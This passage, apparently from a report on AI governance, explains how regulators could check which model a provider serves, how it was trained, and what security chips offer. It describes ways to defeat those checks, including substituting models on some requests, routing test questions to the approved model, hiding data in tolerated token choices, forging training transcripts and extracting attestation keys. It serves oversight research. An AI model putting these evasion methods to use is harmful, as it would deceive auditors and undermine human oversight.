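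Encryption cannot make an examiner independent. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and facilities, but Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. US law already imposes independence rules on financial auditors, as Casper and colleagues point out, and a regulator could impose similar rules on AI examiners without any new technology.

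## Checking which model is running

An audit report applies to one set of weights. If a regulator has approved model A, an outsider must still confirm that the unaltered model produces the answers users receive. A published hash of A's weights can't show this.

Companies that serve models (providers) can save money by substituting a smaller model or a *quantized* copy of the same model, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Providers can also serve a model incorrectly by mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the model from choosing its most likely next tokens, so some English prompts got Thai or Chinese characters in reply. A regulator may also worry that a provider has fine-tuned away the model's safety training.

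An outsider can check in four ways, listed here roughly from weakest and cheapest to strongest and most expensive.

| Method | What the provider supplies | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs | Ordinary access | Sample answers from A, or its weights |
| Re-running logged requests | A complete log and its technical settings | A's weights |
| Fingerprints of internal activity | A few extra bytes per token | A's weights |
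| Zero-knowledge proofs | A proof for each answer checked | A commitment to A's weights |

### Comparing outputs

A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. The auditor therefore has to compare a set of many answers from A with a set from the served model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) measures how often two answers agree, token by token, within each set and between the two sets. Suppose A answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the served model answers "yes" 50% of the time and "no" otherwise. Two of A's answers agree 58% of the time, two of the served model's agree 50% of the time, and one from each agree 50% of the time. The test score is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08, whereas two identical models would score zero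 on average. To see whether chance could explain the score, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two sets and recalculate the score.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected changes such as quantization 77.4% of the time in the median case. It also detected slight fine-tuning more than half the time. Gao and colleagues then ran it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

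A provider that cheats on only some requests is much harder to catch. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated a provider that used an 8-bit copy for 20% of requests in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, and the same test flagged it no more often than it would flag an honest provider. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the approved model. Some services report the probabilities of their output tokens, which are stronger evidence than text, but a provider can stop reporting them.

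Honest providers also differ from each other, because they choose their own randomness settings and add their own instructions to prompts. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by using A's weights to calculate how surprising each answer would be if A had written it. The method adjusts for any shift common to all the answers, then counts those that still look out of place. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting this in 13 of 16 cases. It falsely flagged each of 26 honest services at most 7% of the time.

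However, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model in one case, the method detected it at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute answered a quarter of 400 requests. This is a bad failure for a regulator, who may be worried about exactly this kind of slight change to the approved model. Tests can also flag honest changes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that its test flagged a different model 78% of the time, but also flagged the same model 61% of the time after a change in how much reasoning it did.

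### Re-running logged requests

An auditor with more access can recompute some of the answers:

1. The provider logs every request and answer, and regularly publishes a hash of the log.
2. The auditor then picks entries at random.
3. The provider hands over those entries. The auditor checks them against the hash and runs the same requests on her own copy of A.

The arithmetic is the same as for the 300 safeguard tests described earlier. If the provider altered a fraction p of the answers, k random checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 95% for p = 1% and k = 300. For the same p, 300 checks work almost as well on a billion answers as on a million. Smaller fractions need more checks. If the provider altered one answer in a million, 300 checks would have only a 0.03% chance of finding an altered answer. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without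 Performance Tradeoffs*, calculates that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records.

The provider can't limit its honest answers to the entries the auditor will check, because it doesn't know which ones she will choose, but it can leave entries out of the log. Customers could catch some omissions by checking that the log includes their own conversations. A later section covers proposals to record all the traffic of a computing cluster. Re-running entries gives the auditor the model's weights and users' private conversations, so the provider and auditor might do it inside an enclave like the one in the previous section.

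The random choice of tokens is easy to reproduce, because computers generate the randomness from a starting number called a *seed*. If the provider logs the seed, the auditor can repeat the same choices. She can also feed the whole text to the model at once and check each token, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer one token at a time.

### Why the same model gives different numbers

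Two machines may produce different outputs even with the same weights, request and seed. Computers store most numbers in a model with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

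A graphics chip splits long sums into pieces and adds them in an order that depends on the chip and on its *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic. The software often chooses a kernel according to the *batch size*, the number of requests the server is processing together, so an answer can depend on how busy the server was. The resulting numerical differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied, and the rest of the answer may then be different. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always pick its most likely token.

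One response is to accept small differences. When Karvonen and colleagues re-ran answers with the same seed, over 98% of the tokens matched, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. Their test adds up how far each token departs from the auditor's own choice. It could distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens.

But a dishonest provider can use whatever differences the auditor accepts to hide information. Suppose she accepts either of two tokens at 2% of positions. A 1,000-token answer then has 20 positions where the provider can choose either token, so it can hide 20 bits. A million such answers could smuggle 2.5 megabytes out of a closely monitored data centre. Cankaya also points out that a provider could blame rounding for differences that came from modified software or from unreported requests in the same batch. Statistical checks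 can limit how much a provider hides this way, but they can't eliminate it.

### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya shows that an auditor often doesn't need a tolerance. He ran models on NVIDIA chips with two widely used software packages, without special settings, and got identical results down to the last bit whenever he fixed the relevant conditions. The provider has to record five things:

- the model of chip
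- the exact weights, in the numerical format used to serve them
- how it divides the work among chips
- the versions of all software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step

Only the last changes from moment to moment, and it is a single whole number when the server handles prompts and answer generation separately. The content of the other requests in the batch never affected the result. The provider doesn't have to slow down its service, and the auditor can pass or fail each answer. MIRI, where Cankaya works, says the paper won the best paper award at the 2026 workshop on technical AI governance.

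The auditor doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA chips, and it matched every intermediate value he compared in the main building blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model. He estimates that about three high-end server processors could do the arithmetic for re-running 3,200 exchanges a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, on a model with 100 billion active parameters. Imitating the rounding as well would probably take at least ten times as many processors, which is still very few for a large provider.

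The method has several limits. Some kernels add partial results in whatever order they finish, and nobody can reproduce that order afterwards. Cankaya found this only in certain kernels for compressed models, but it is more common in training, which he didn't test. He worked only with NVIDIA chips. His imitation program handles only dense models, while most frontier models are mixtures of experts. The mixture-of-experts models he tested did give repeatable results on real chips, with one exception. The auditor also needs the provider's exact software, which a company may guard almost as closely as its weights.

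Developers can also use whole-number arithmetic. Adding whole numbers causes no rounding error, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on ordinary processors and graphics chips. Other developers write kernels that give the same result at any batch size. Cankaya cites one set that reduced speed by about 20%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims almost no loss. Because batch size doesn't affect the outputs of these kernels, the provider no longer has to record it, but the auditor also can't use the outputs to detect unreported requests.

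### Fingerprints of internal activity

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. The provider can send a short summary of them with each answer, and the auditor can later run the text through A and check whether she gets the same summary. The summary can be an ordinary hash of the last layer's activations if both sides can reproduce those activations bit for bit. Otherwise a hash is useless, because the smallest rounding difference changes the hash completely.

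TOPLOC, a method from 2025, stores a compressed record of the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer. It allows for small differences, but Karvonen and colleagues say it allows too much to catch minor changes such as quantization. Their alternative uses random weights known to both sides to combine all the activations into a few numbers. It needed two tokens to distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly, while their test on the text alone needed 300. It also matched the accuracy of earlier fingerprints with 25 to 75% less data. Methods of this kind typically add 5 to 20 bytes per token.

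A matching fingerprint shows that someone ran A on the text, but not that A wrote it. A provider could write an answer with another model, run A over the finished text, and send a matching fingerprint. Running both models would save the provider no money, but it might do so anyway to give users forbidden answers. The auditor can detect this by also checking the tokens against the logged seed.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

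Proving that an answer came from A without revealing A's weights takes four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, and the regulator confirms that it belongs to model A.
2. The provider expresses the network as equations between whole numbers. Additions and multiplications translate directly, and for more complicated functions both sides can agree on a table of values.
3. The provider runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights, the request and the answer satisfy all the equations.
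4. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment.

The proof would be of little use if checking it took as long as running the model, so proof systems use random checks. Suppose a provider claims that two tables of numbers, X and Y, each with 10,000 rows and columns, multiply to give Z. Repeating the calculation in the standard way takes a trillion multiplications. The auditor can instead choose a random list of numbers r and compare X(Yr) with Zr, which takes 300 million. If Z is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems for language models extend this idea to numbers the auditor can't see. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that with zkLLM, a system from 2024, a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check.

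Proving has become much faster since then. *Sable* (2026) compares recent systems by proving time per parameter per token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The table adds rough estimates of the time to run a model normally, assuming two operations per parameter per token on a chip working at 40% of its peak speed.

| System | Model | Proving time | Ordinary time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
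| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 30.2 | 0.016 | About 1,900 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.48 to 0.75 | 0.005 | About 95 to 150 |
| FlashProve (2026) | A larger mixture of experts | 0.56 per active parameter | 0.005 | About 110 |

The ordinary times are for an A100 chip in the first row and an H100 in the others, although Sable used a different chip. They assume the chip processes the whole text at once. Generating tokens one by one uses a chip less efficiently, so the true ratios for a chatbot would be lower. Better hardware accounts for part of the improvement since zkLLM. Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, while FlashProve does.

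zkLLM may be able to prove a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter model in about 13 minutes, plus the time to commit to the weights. This estimate relies on *Sable*'s figure for zkLLM, which implies that a single 803-second proof covers about 2,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an older estimate of 18 days, which makes such proofs look impractical but assumes a separate 803-second proof for every token.

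Proving every answer would still multiply a provider's computing bill about a hundredfold, but here too the auditor can request proofs for a random sample. At Sable's speed, one chip would take at most about two hours to prove 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each from the 32-billion-parameter model. Cost is therefore a weaker objection than in 2024, at least for models of this size.

Researchers have handled larger models by proving only part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied proofs of randomly sampled layers to a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, though only in a single run. If a provider tampered with one of that model's 80 layers, an auditor who checked eight would have a 10% chance of catching it on each answer. By checking repeatedly, the auditor would soon catch a provider that tampered regularly.

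The proof covers a version of the model rewritten in whole numbers, which may give slightly different answers from the floating-point version that customers use. The provider would have to serve the rewritten version or reproduce the original's rounding exactly in the equations. Cai and colleagues prefer to have the chip sign a statement identifying the software and weights it is running. This method, covered in a later section, takes much less computation but requires trusting the chip's maker.

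### Answers the auditor never sees

All four methods can at best show that A produced the answers the auditor checked. If A has a backdoor that the regulator's tests missed, even a perfect proof that users are getting A will not reveal it. The same weights can also behave very differently under different instructions from the provider, or without the filter that screened their answers during testing, so the approval needs to specify the instructions and the filter as well.

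The auditor also can't conclude that the provider runs no other models. A company could serve A to the public from one data centre, where every check succeeds, and run an unapproved model for its own staff in another. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of governing models in use, including verification methods, and found none adequate against a state that runs the models itself. A state could keep an accurate log at a site known to inspectors while working secretly at another.

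## Checking how a model was trained

A regulator who knows which model is running may still need to know how the developer trained it. Whether a model exceeds a compute threshold depends on how many operations its training took. Other rules could require certain training data, such as examples of refusing dangerous requests, or forbid other data, such as pirated books or instructions for breaking into computers. It is easier for a developer to show that it used particular data than to show that it did not. Researchers have tried the methods below only on models much smaller than today's largest.

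### Re-running parts of a transcript

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model. Their method relies on a transcript:

1. The developer starts from random weights drawn in a declared way, or from an earlier model that has its own transcript.
2. During training, it saves the weights at regular intervals (*checkpoints*). It also records its settings, the order of the data and a hash of each batch.
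3. It encrypts the transcript for the auditor, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
4. The auditor picks some segments and checks their data against the hashes. She then loads the checkpoint at the start of each segment and repeats the training up to the next one.
5. She accepts a segment if her weights end up close enough to the developer's.

In the one-weight model from the first section, a training step on the example that pairs 2 with 6 changed w from 2.6 to 2.92. An auditor who repeats the step also gets 2.92. If the developer had secretly used an example that pairs 2 with 7 instead, its checkpoint would be 3.32, and the auditor would see that the two values don't match.

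An auditor who repeats part of a training run has to allow for some difference in the weights because of rounding, and the differences build up over many steps. When Jia and colleagues repeated a single training step on a small image classifier, they got almost exactly the same weights. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and data order, the final weights were about 96% as far from the originals as those of an independently trained model. The auditor therefore has to check short segments of the run.

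Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, then produced forged transcripts that passed these checks. The forgeries exploited the tolerance for rounding and the auditor's predictable choice of segments, since the original method re-ran those with the largest weight changes. Fang and colleagues didn't find a way to construct, with little computation, a false transcript in which every step was genuine, but they concluded that nobody can currently prove the method robust. A proof would require a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

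Choosing segments at random would remove one of these weaknesses, but the developer would have to store a checkpoint for every segment. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B's weights takes about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. If Meta had divided the run into 10,000 segments, the checkpoints would fill about 8 petabytes, or several times that with the extra numbers needed to resume training. An auditor who re-ran 300 random segments would have a 95% chance of catching a developer that had falsified 1% of them. This would take 3% of the original compute, or about 27 days on 1,000 H100s at 50% utilisation. A government could afford to run this check on a few models a year.

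The method also suits ownership disputes better than regulation. In an ownership dispute, a developer has to show that it did *at least* a certain amount of training, whereas a developer subject to a compute threshold has to show that it did *at most* a certain amount. A thief also gains nothing from a forgery that costs more than training the model, but a developer hiding forbidden data may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the model.

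### Checking that the data match the model

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) designed the checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* for this harder case. They start from the problem that different data can change the weights in the same way. In the one-weight model, an example that pairs 1 with 4.2 would also change w from 2.6 to 2.92, so a matching checkpoint doesn't prove which example the developer used.

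One safeguard is to let the dataset determine the order of training. The developer hashes every item, combines the hashes with a random number, and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed fixes the starting weights and the data order. Changing a single item changes the whole order unpredictably, so the developer can't tailor an item to the weights the model will have when it reaches that item.

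The auditor also tests whether the model was trained on the declared data. Language models temporarily memorize what they have just trained on, so their loss on a passage drops, relative to similar text held out of training, in the first checkpoint after they train on it. By testing 1% of the data in each segment, Choi and colleagues could detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of a segment. They estimate that their new checks use 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any segments the auditor re-runs.

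The memorization test can't find extra data, because the auditor doesn't know what to test for. In one experiment, adding 5% computer code to a segment of ordinary web text made the weights change unusually much, and re-running the segment confirmed the problem. But a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. Choi and colleagues concede that their method can't detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, both of which may need very little data.

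The fixed order also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training data during training. Baker and colleagues note the same limit for re-running segments between checkpoints. Both methods therefore exclude an important part of how developers make frontier models.

### Getting identical weights on different chips

If the auditor could reproduce training exactly, she wouldn't have to allow for small differences, which a forger could exploit. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved exact reproduction on three types of NVIDIA chip. The developer calculates in higher precision than the model needs and rounds after each intermediate step. The developer's and auditor's chips usually round to the same number, but they can differ when a value falls near a rounding boundary.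 When rounding to whole numbers, for example, one chip might compute 2.4999 and round down to 2, while the other computes 2.5001 and rounds up to 3. The developer logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor follows the log.

The two sides can then compare hashes of their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, they compare the hashes at the halfway point to see which half contains the first difference, then repeat this within that half. With 1,024 checkpoints, about ten comparisons are enough to find where the two runs diverged. A judge then has to rerun only the training between the last matching checkpoint and the next one to decide who is right.

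In a prototype, training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor repeated the entire run, which would roughly double the cost of training a frontier model, although she could re-run random segments instead. The log is a bigger obstacle. For GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, it took up about 18 megabytes per step of 512 tokens. At the same rate per token, the log for Llama 3.1 405B would fill about 550 petabytes, and a larger model also has more values to log per token. Srivastava and colleagues found that the auditor needed only a tiny fraction of the entries, but they couldn't predict which ones. They left the case of training spread over many chips to future work.

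### Proving the training without showing it

All these methods let the auditor see the weights and at least some of the data. A zero-knowledge proof of training would instead show that a committed model came from a committed dataset through the agreed procedure, while keeping both secret. It must cover the backward pass and the update of every weight, as well as the forward pass that a proof of inference covers.

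Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, produced a zero-knowledge proof of training for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Each training step on 16 images took 15 minutes to prove. At that rate, proving a single pass through a standard set of 50,000 images would take more than a month, and Jia and colleagues trained their classifiers for 200 passes. However, the proof is only 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of how long the training was.

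| Method | Largest model tested | Extra cost | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | 23 million parameters | Storing checkpoints and re-running segments | Weights and sampled data |
| Data order and memorization tests | 124 million for simulated cheating, 1 billion for memorization | 1.3% of training compute, plus re-running suspicious segments | The full transcript |
| Logged rounding | 117 million parameters | 20 to 40% more training time, large logs and a second run | The full transcript |
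| Zero-knowledge proof of training | 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per step | Commitments and a proof |

Llama 3.1 405B has about 40,000 times as many parameters as the model in the last row, and its training took about six million times as much compute as the run on which Choi and colleagues simulated cheating.

Other systems are faster on narrower tasks. *zkDL* (2023) reports proving each step in less than a second for an eight-layer network, also with 10 million parameters, though a different design makes the times hard to compare. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Proving each step takes 17 to 31 seconds, depending on how many weights the developer adds. At the lower figure, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days. A regulator may therefore be able to ask companies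 that adapt approved models for such proofs long before anyone can prove a full training run.

The newest work, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), tests the finished model because, it says, proving the training run would take a prohibitive amount of computation for large language models. The developer commits to the final weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what loss the model gets on it. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. Cheating on the test is hard because the developer can't adjust the model after seeing the text, but the proof doesn't show how much compute or which data the developer used to train it.

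### Looking for training data from outside

An outsider without a transcript can look for traces of the training data in the model. *Membership inference* tests whether a particular document was in that data. A model usually has a slightly lower loss on text it has trained on, but its loss is also lower on documents that are easy to predict. The strongest tests therefore compare the model with many *reference models*, some trained with the document and some without, to see which group it resembles.

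Suppose the loss on a document averages 2.50 in models that never saw it and 2.45 in models that did, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. If the auditor sets her threshold so that she wrongly accuses 1% of innocent developers, she will catch only about 3% of guilty ones. If she compares a random training document with a random unseen one and picks the one with the lower loss, she will identify the training document about 64% of the time.

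Early results on language models looked better than this, partly because of a mistake in how researchers chose the documents. They often took training documents from before a model's cutoff date and unseen ones from after it, so a program could tell the two groups apart by the events and dates they mentioned, without using the model. In 2024, Duan and colleagues compared documents from the same sources and found that most tests did barely better than guessing. Telling the groups apart is hard because large models see most training documents only once or a few times, and because unseen documents share many phrases with training documents.

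In 2025, Hayes and colleagues tried the stronger tests with reference models on language models of up to a billion parameters. The tests did better than chance, but in realistic conditions they picked the right document less than 70% of the time. Many verdicts on individual documents were so unstable that they were no better than a coin toss. The tests are therefore far too unreliable to support a regulator's accusation that a developer used a particular document.

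*Dataset inference* combines the weak evidence from many documents. With 200 training documents and 200 comparable unseen ones, the difference of 0.05 in the example above would be five standard errors, which is very strong evidence. The hardest part is often finding unseen documents that are truly comparable. A newspaper could compare its published articles with unpublished drafts, but if the drafts are less polished, the model will predict them less accurately even if it was trained on neither, and the test will wrongly indicate that the developer trained on the articles.

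Publishers can avoid this problem by generating, say, 1,000 random strings before publication, including one in their articles and keeping the others secret. If a model wasn't trained on the published string, the chance that its loss is lower on that string than on any of the others is 1 in 1,000. The test doesn't work for documents already published without such a string, and a developer may filter out odd-looking text.

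Reproducing a long passage word for word is also good evidence that a model was trained on it. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a language model with 6 billion parameters had memorized at least 1% of its training text. They also found that larger models memorized more and that repeated passages were more likely to be memorized. A model may still have learned a famous paragraph from a quotation on another website. Failure to reproduce a passage is very weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, because models memorize only a small part of their training text.

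*Data attribution* traces an output back to the training data. For its openly documented OLMo models, the Allen Institute for AI offers a tool that takes seconds to search trillions of training tokens for exact matches to an answer. But a match doesn't show that the passage caused the answer. *Influence functions* try to estimate the cause by approximating how an output would change if a training example were given more weight in training. In 2023, Anthropic applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but it could search only part of the training data. Both methods need the training data, so they can't identify a source that the developer has concealed.

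### Proving that something was left out

A negative result from any of these outside tests is weak evidence that the data wasn't used, and the developer can dispute a positive one. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) showed for small models that an owner can respond to an accusation with a false training transcript in which the document never appears. According to Choi and colleagues, fixing the data order rules out this kind of forgery. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) uses similar training logs to show that claims to have removed data from a model are not always well defined. If training with and without a document can produce the same weights, no one can tell from the weights alone whether the developer used it.

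Even a truthful transcript covers only one run. A developer could secretly train a large model on forbidden data and then distil it into a smaller one, and every step in the smaller model's transcript would be genuine.

The developer would have to account for all its computing to rule out secret training runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how the developer could combine signed records of every job to show that none contributed to a forbidden run and that together they used the full capacity of its data centres. This requires a complete list of the developer's chips, a record of what each one did, and a way to check those records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests checking them by using a data centre that both sides trust to re-run a sample of the jobs.

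The sums have to be quite precise. A developer with 20,000 H100s has a yearly capacity of about 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP at peak speed. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation would use 4% of that capacity. The developer could hide the whole run by overstating the length of every declared job by 5%. The auditor would therefore have to time the jobs she re-runs, and allow for idle and broken chips. For a developer with 100,000 chips, the same run would use less than 1% of capacity.

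*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests that the developer could reduce the accounting by keeping some chips in small groups with connections too slow for large-scale training. But Rahman's simulation of training over ordinary internet connections suggests that slow links may not be enough. Baker and colleagues point out that accounting would also make transcripts harder to forge, because the forger would need computing time it couldn't explain.

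Compute accounting is much better at ruling out large hidden training runs than at ruling out training on small amounts of forbidden data. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly eight minutes on 1,000 H100s, which is too little to detect in any realistic accounting of a large data centre. Accounting also covers only the chips the auditor knows about.

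## Relying on security features built into the chip

Compute accounting needs a trustworthy record of what each chip did. The chip could supply that record itself if its owner had no way to alter or forge it. Many data-centre chips can already sign a statement about their identity and the software they are running, which engineers call *remote attestation*:

1. The manufacturer places a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
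2. When the machine starts, code fixed in the chip checks that the manufacturer has signed the *firmware*, the low-level software that controls the hardware. The chip also records hashes, called *measurements*, of the firmware and software it loads.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the measurements.
4. The verifier checks the signature, follows the chain of certificates back to the manufacturer, and compares the measurements with those of the approved software.
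5. If everything matches, the verifier releases the secret data, or the key that decrypts them.

Suppose a regulator has approved a program that counts a chip's operations. If the owner edits the program to skip every second operation, its hash changes and the report no longer matches the approved hash. The owner can't send last month's good report, because it contains the wrong random number. But if the approved program has a bug that makes it miscount, the report will still match, since attestation only identifies software.

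### What current GPUs offer

NVIDIA first extended this protection from ordinary processors to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) describe in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. The H100 runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and it must be used with a processor that has its own enclave, according to Nertney (2023) in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*. The processor places encrypted data in shared memory, and the GPU copies the data and decrypts it internally. A verifier therefore needs evidence from both chips. Intel's attestation service checks the Intel processor and forwards the GPU's evidence to an NVIDIA service, so a regulator who used it would rely on both companies.

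Large training runs need many GPUs, which the early versions handled poorly. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describes a mode that gives each protected virtual machine a single GPU. Another mode leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted, and a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could compromise data on those links.

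NVIDIA says its newer Rubin platform has the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack. That would make Ansari's objection that GPU enclaves don't support multi-GPU work out of date. But a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, so a cluster the size of the one Meta used for Llama 3.1 would fill about 228 racks. A regulator would need a valid report from every rack and protected links between racks.

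### When the attacker owns the machine

Enclaves are meant to protect data and programs even from someone who controls all the other software on a server, as Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains. But a developer under examination can also physically open its own servers. A report by the research organisation RAND, quoted by Ansari, concludes that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that the longer chips stay in use, the more time an adversary has to find a way around their security.

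In autumn 2025, researchers showed how cheap such attacks can be. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM, and researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap and then TEE.fail. The cost figures in the table below come from KU Leuven, Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) and SecurityWeek. The table also includes Fabricked, a 2026 attack that Tom's Hardware describes.

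| Attack | Guarantee that failed | Access needed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Secrecy of protected memory, and its protection against changes, on Intel and AMD servers | Physical | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Secrecy of protected memory on Intel servers, including attestation keys | Physical | At most $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Secrecy on newer Intel and AMD servers, including attestation keys | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 |
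| Fabricked | Secrecy and integrity on AMD servers; also allows forged attestation reports | Software only | None given |

For governance, the loss of attestation keys is the worst of these failures. An owner who extracts a server's key can sign a report that approved software is running when it isn't, and the regulator will see a valid signature with a valid certificate chain. According to SecurityWeek's coverage of TEE.fail, stolen keys could also undermine NVIDIA's GPU protections, letting an attacker run AI workloads without an enclave.

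Intel and AMD replied that they had never claimed to stop physical attacks of this kind. Intel did not plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public register of vulnerabilities, and it kept to that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. AMD has sometimes gone beyond its stated scope. For example, its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates against a different physical attack. *TEE Anchor* (2026) states that fully fixing Battering RAM and TEE.fail would require new memory encryption hardware, and that well-guarded data centres are harder to attack in this way.

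Intel advises anyone relying on a server to find out how well its owner protects it physically, and notes that owners can prove which machines they control. This doesn't help a regulator much when the owner guarding the machine is also the party being checked.

### Hardware designed for governance

The cheapest proposal uses counters already on the chip. H100s count arithmetic operations, memory use and network traffic, and a licence could cap each of these. But engineers designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined owner, though it might suit domestic regulation of cooperative companies.

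RAND's report describes *offline licensing*, in which a GPU's performance falls to 1% of its normal level when its licence expires. A company with 10,000 unlicensed chips would have the computing power of about 100 licensed ones. Intel already uses a similar idea commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small *security blocks* across each chip. Each block controls a small but essential part of the chip, such as an addition circuit or a switch that routes data. It also holds a usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. To raise the allowance, the block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits.

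Suppose each licence adds 1,000 units. The block uses one unit each time it performs its function, and it stops after the thousandth until it receives another licence. An owner can't reuse an old licence, because the block generates a new random number for each request. A hidden chip will also run out of units without anyone having to send it an "off" signal.

Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. With 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is

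10,000 × 40,000 / 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5%

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once designers add defences against attackers who measure a block's power use or try to disrupt its checks. Even if these defences quadrupled the size of each block, the blocks would use only 2% of the chip's transistors. Issuing licences may be a more serious problem, because if a million such chips renewed their licences twice a day, the authority would have to sign about 230,000 every second.

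The large number of blocks makes a physical attack harder, because an attacker who usually needs to find one weak point would have to get past thousands of them without damaging the functions they control. The blocks in the main design also store no secret to extract. An attacker would do better to steal the authority's signing key and issue unlimited licences. Petrie therefore suggests that several parties sign each licence, and that different batches of chips use different keys. Losing every copy of a key would permanently disable the chips that depend on it.

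These blocks limit how much a chip can be used, but they don't record what it was used for. A developer could use the same allowance for training or for answering customers' questions. Checking whether a training run crossed a threshold would require knowing which operations on which chips belonged to that run.

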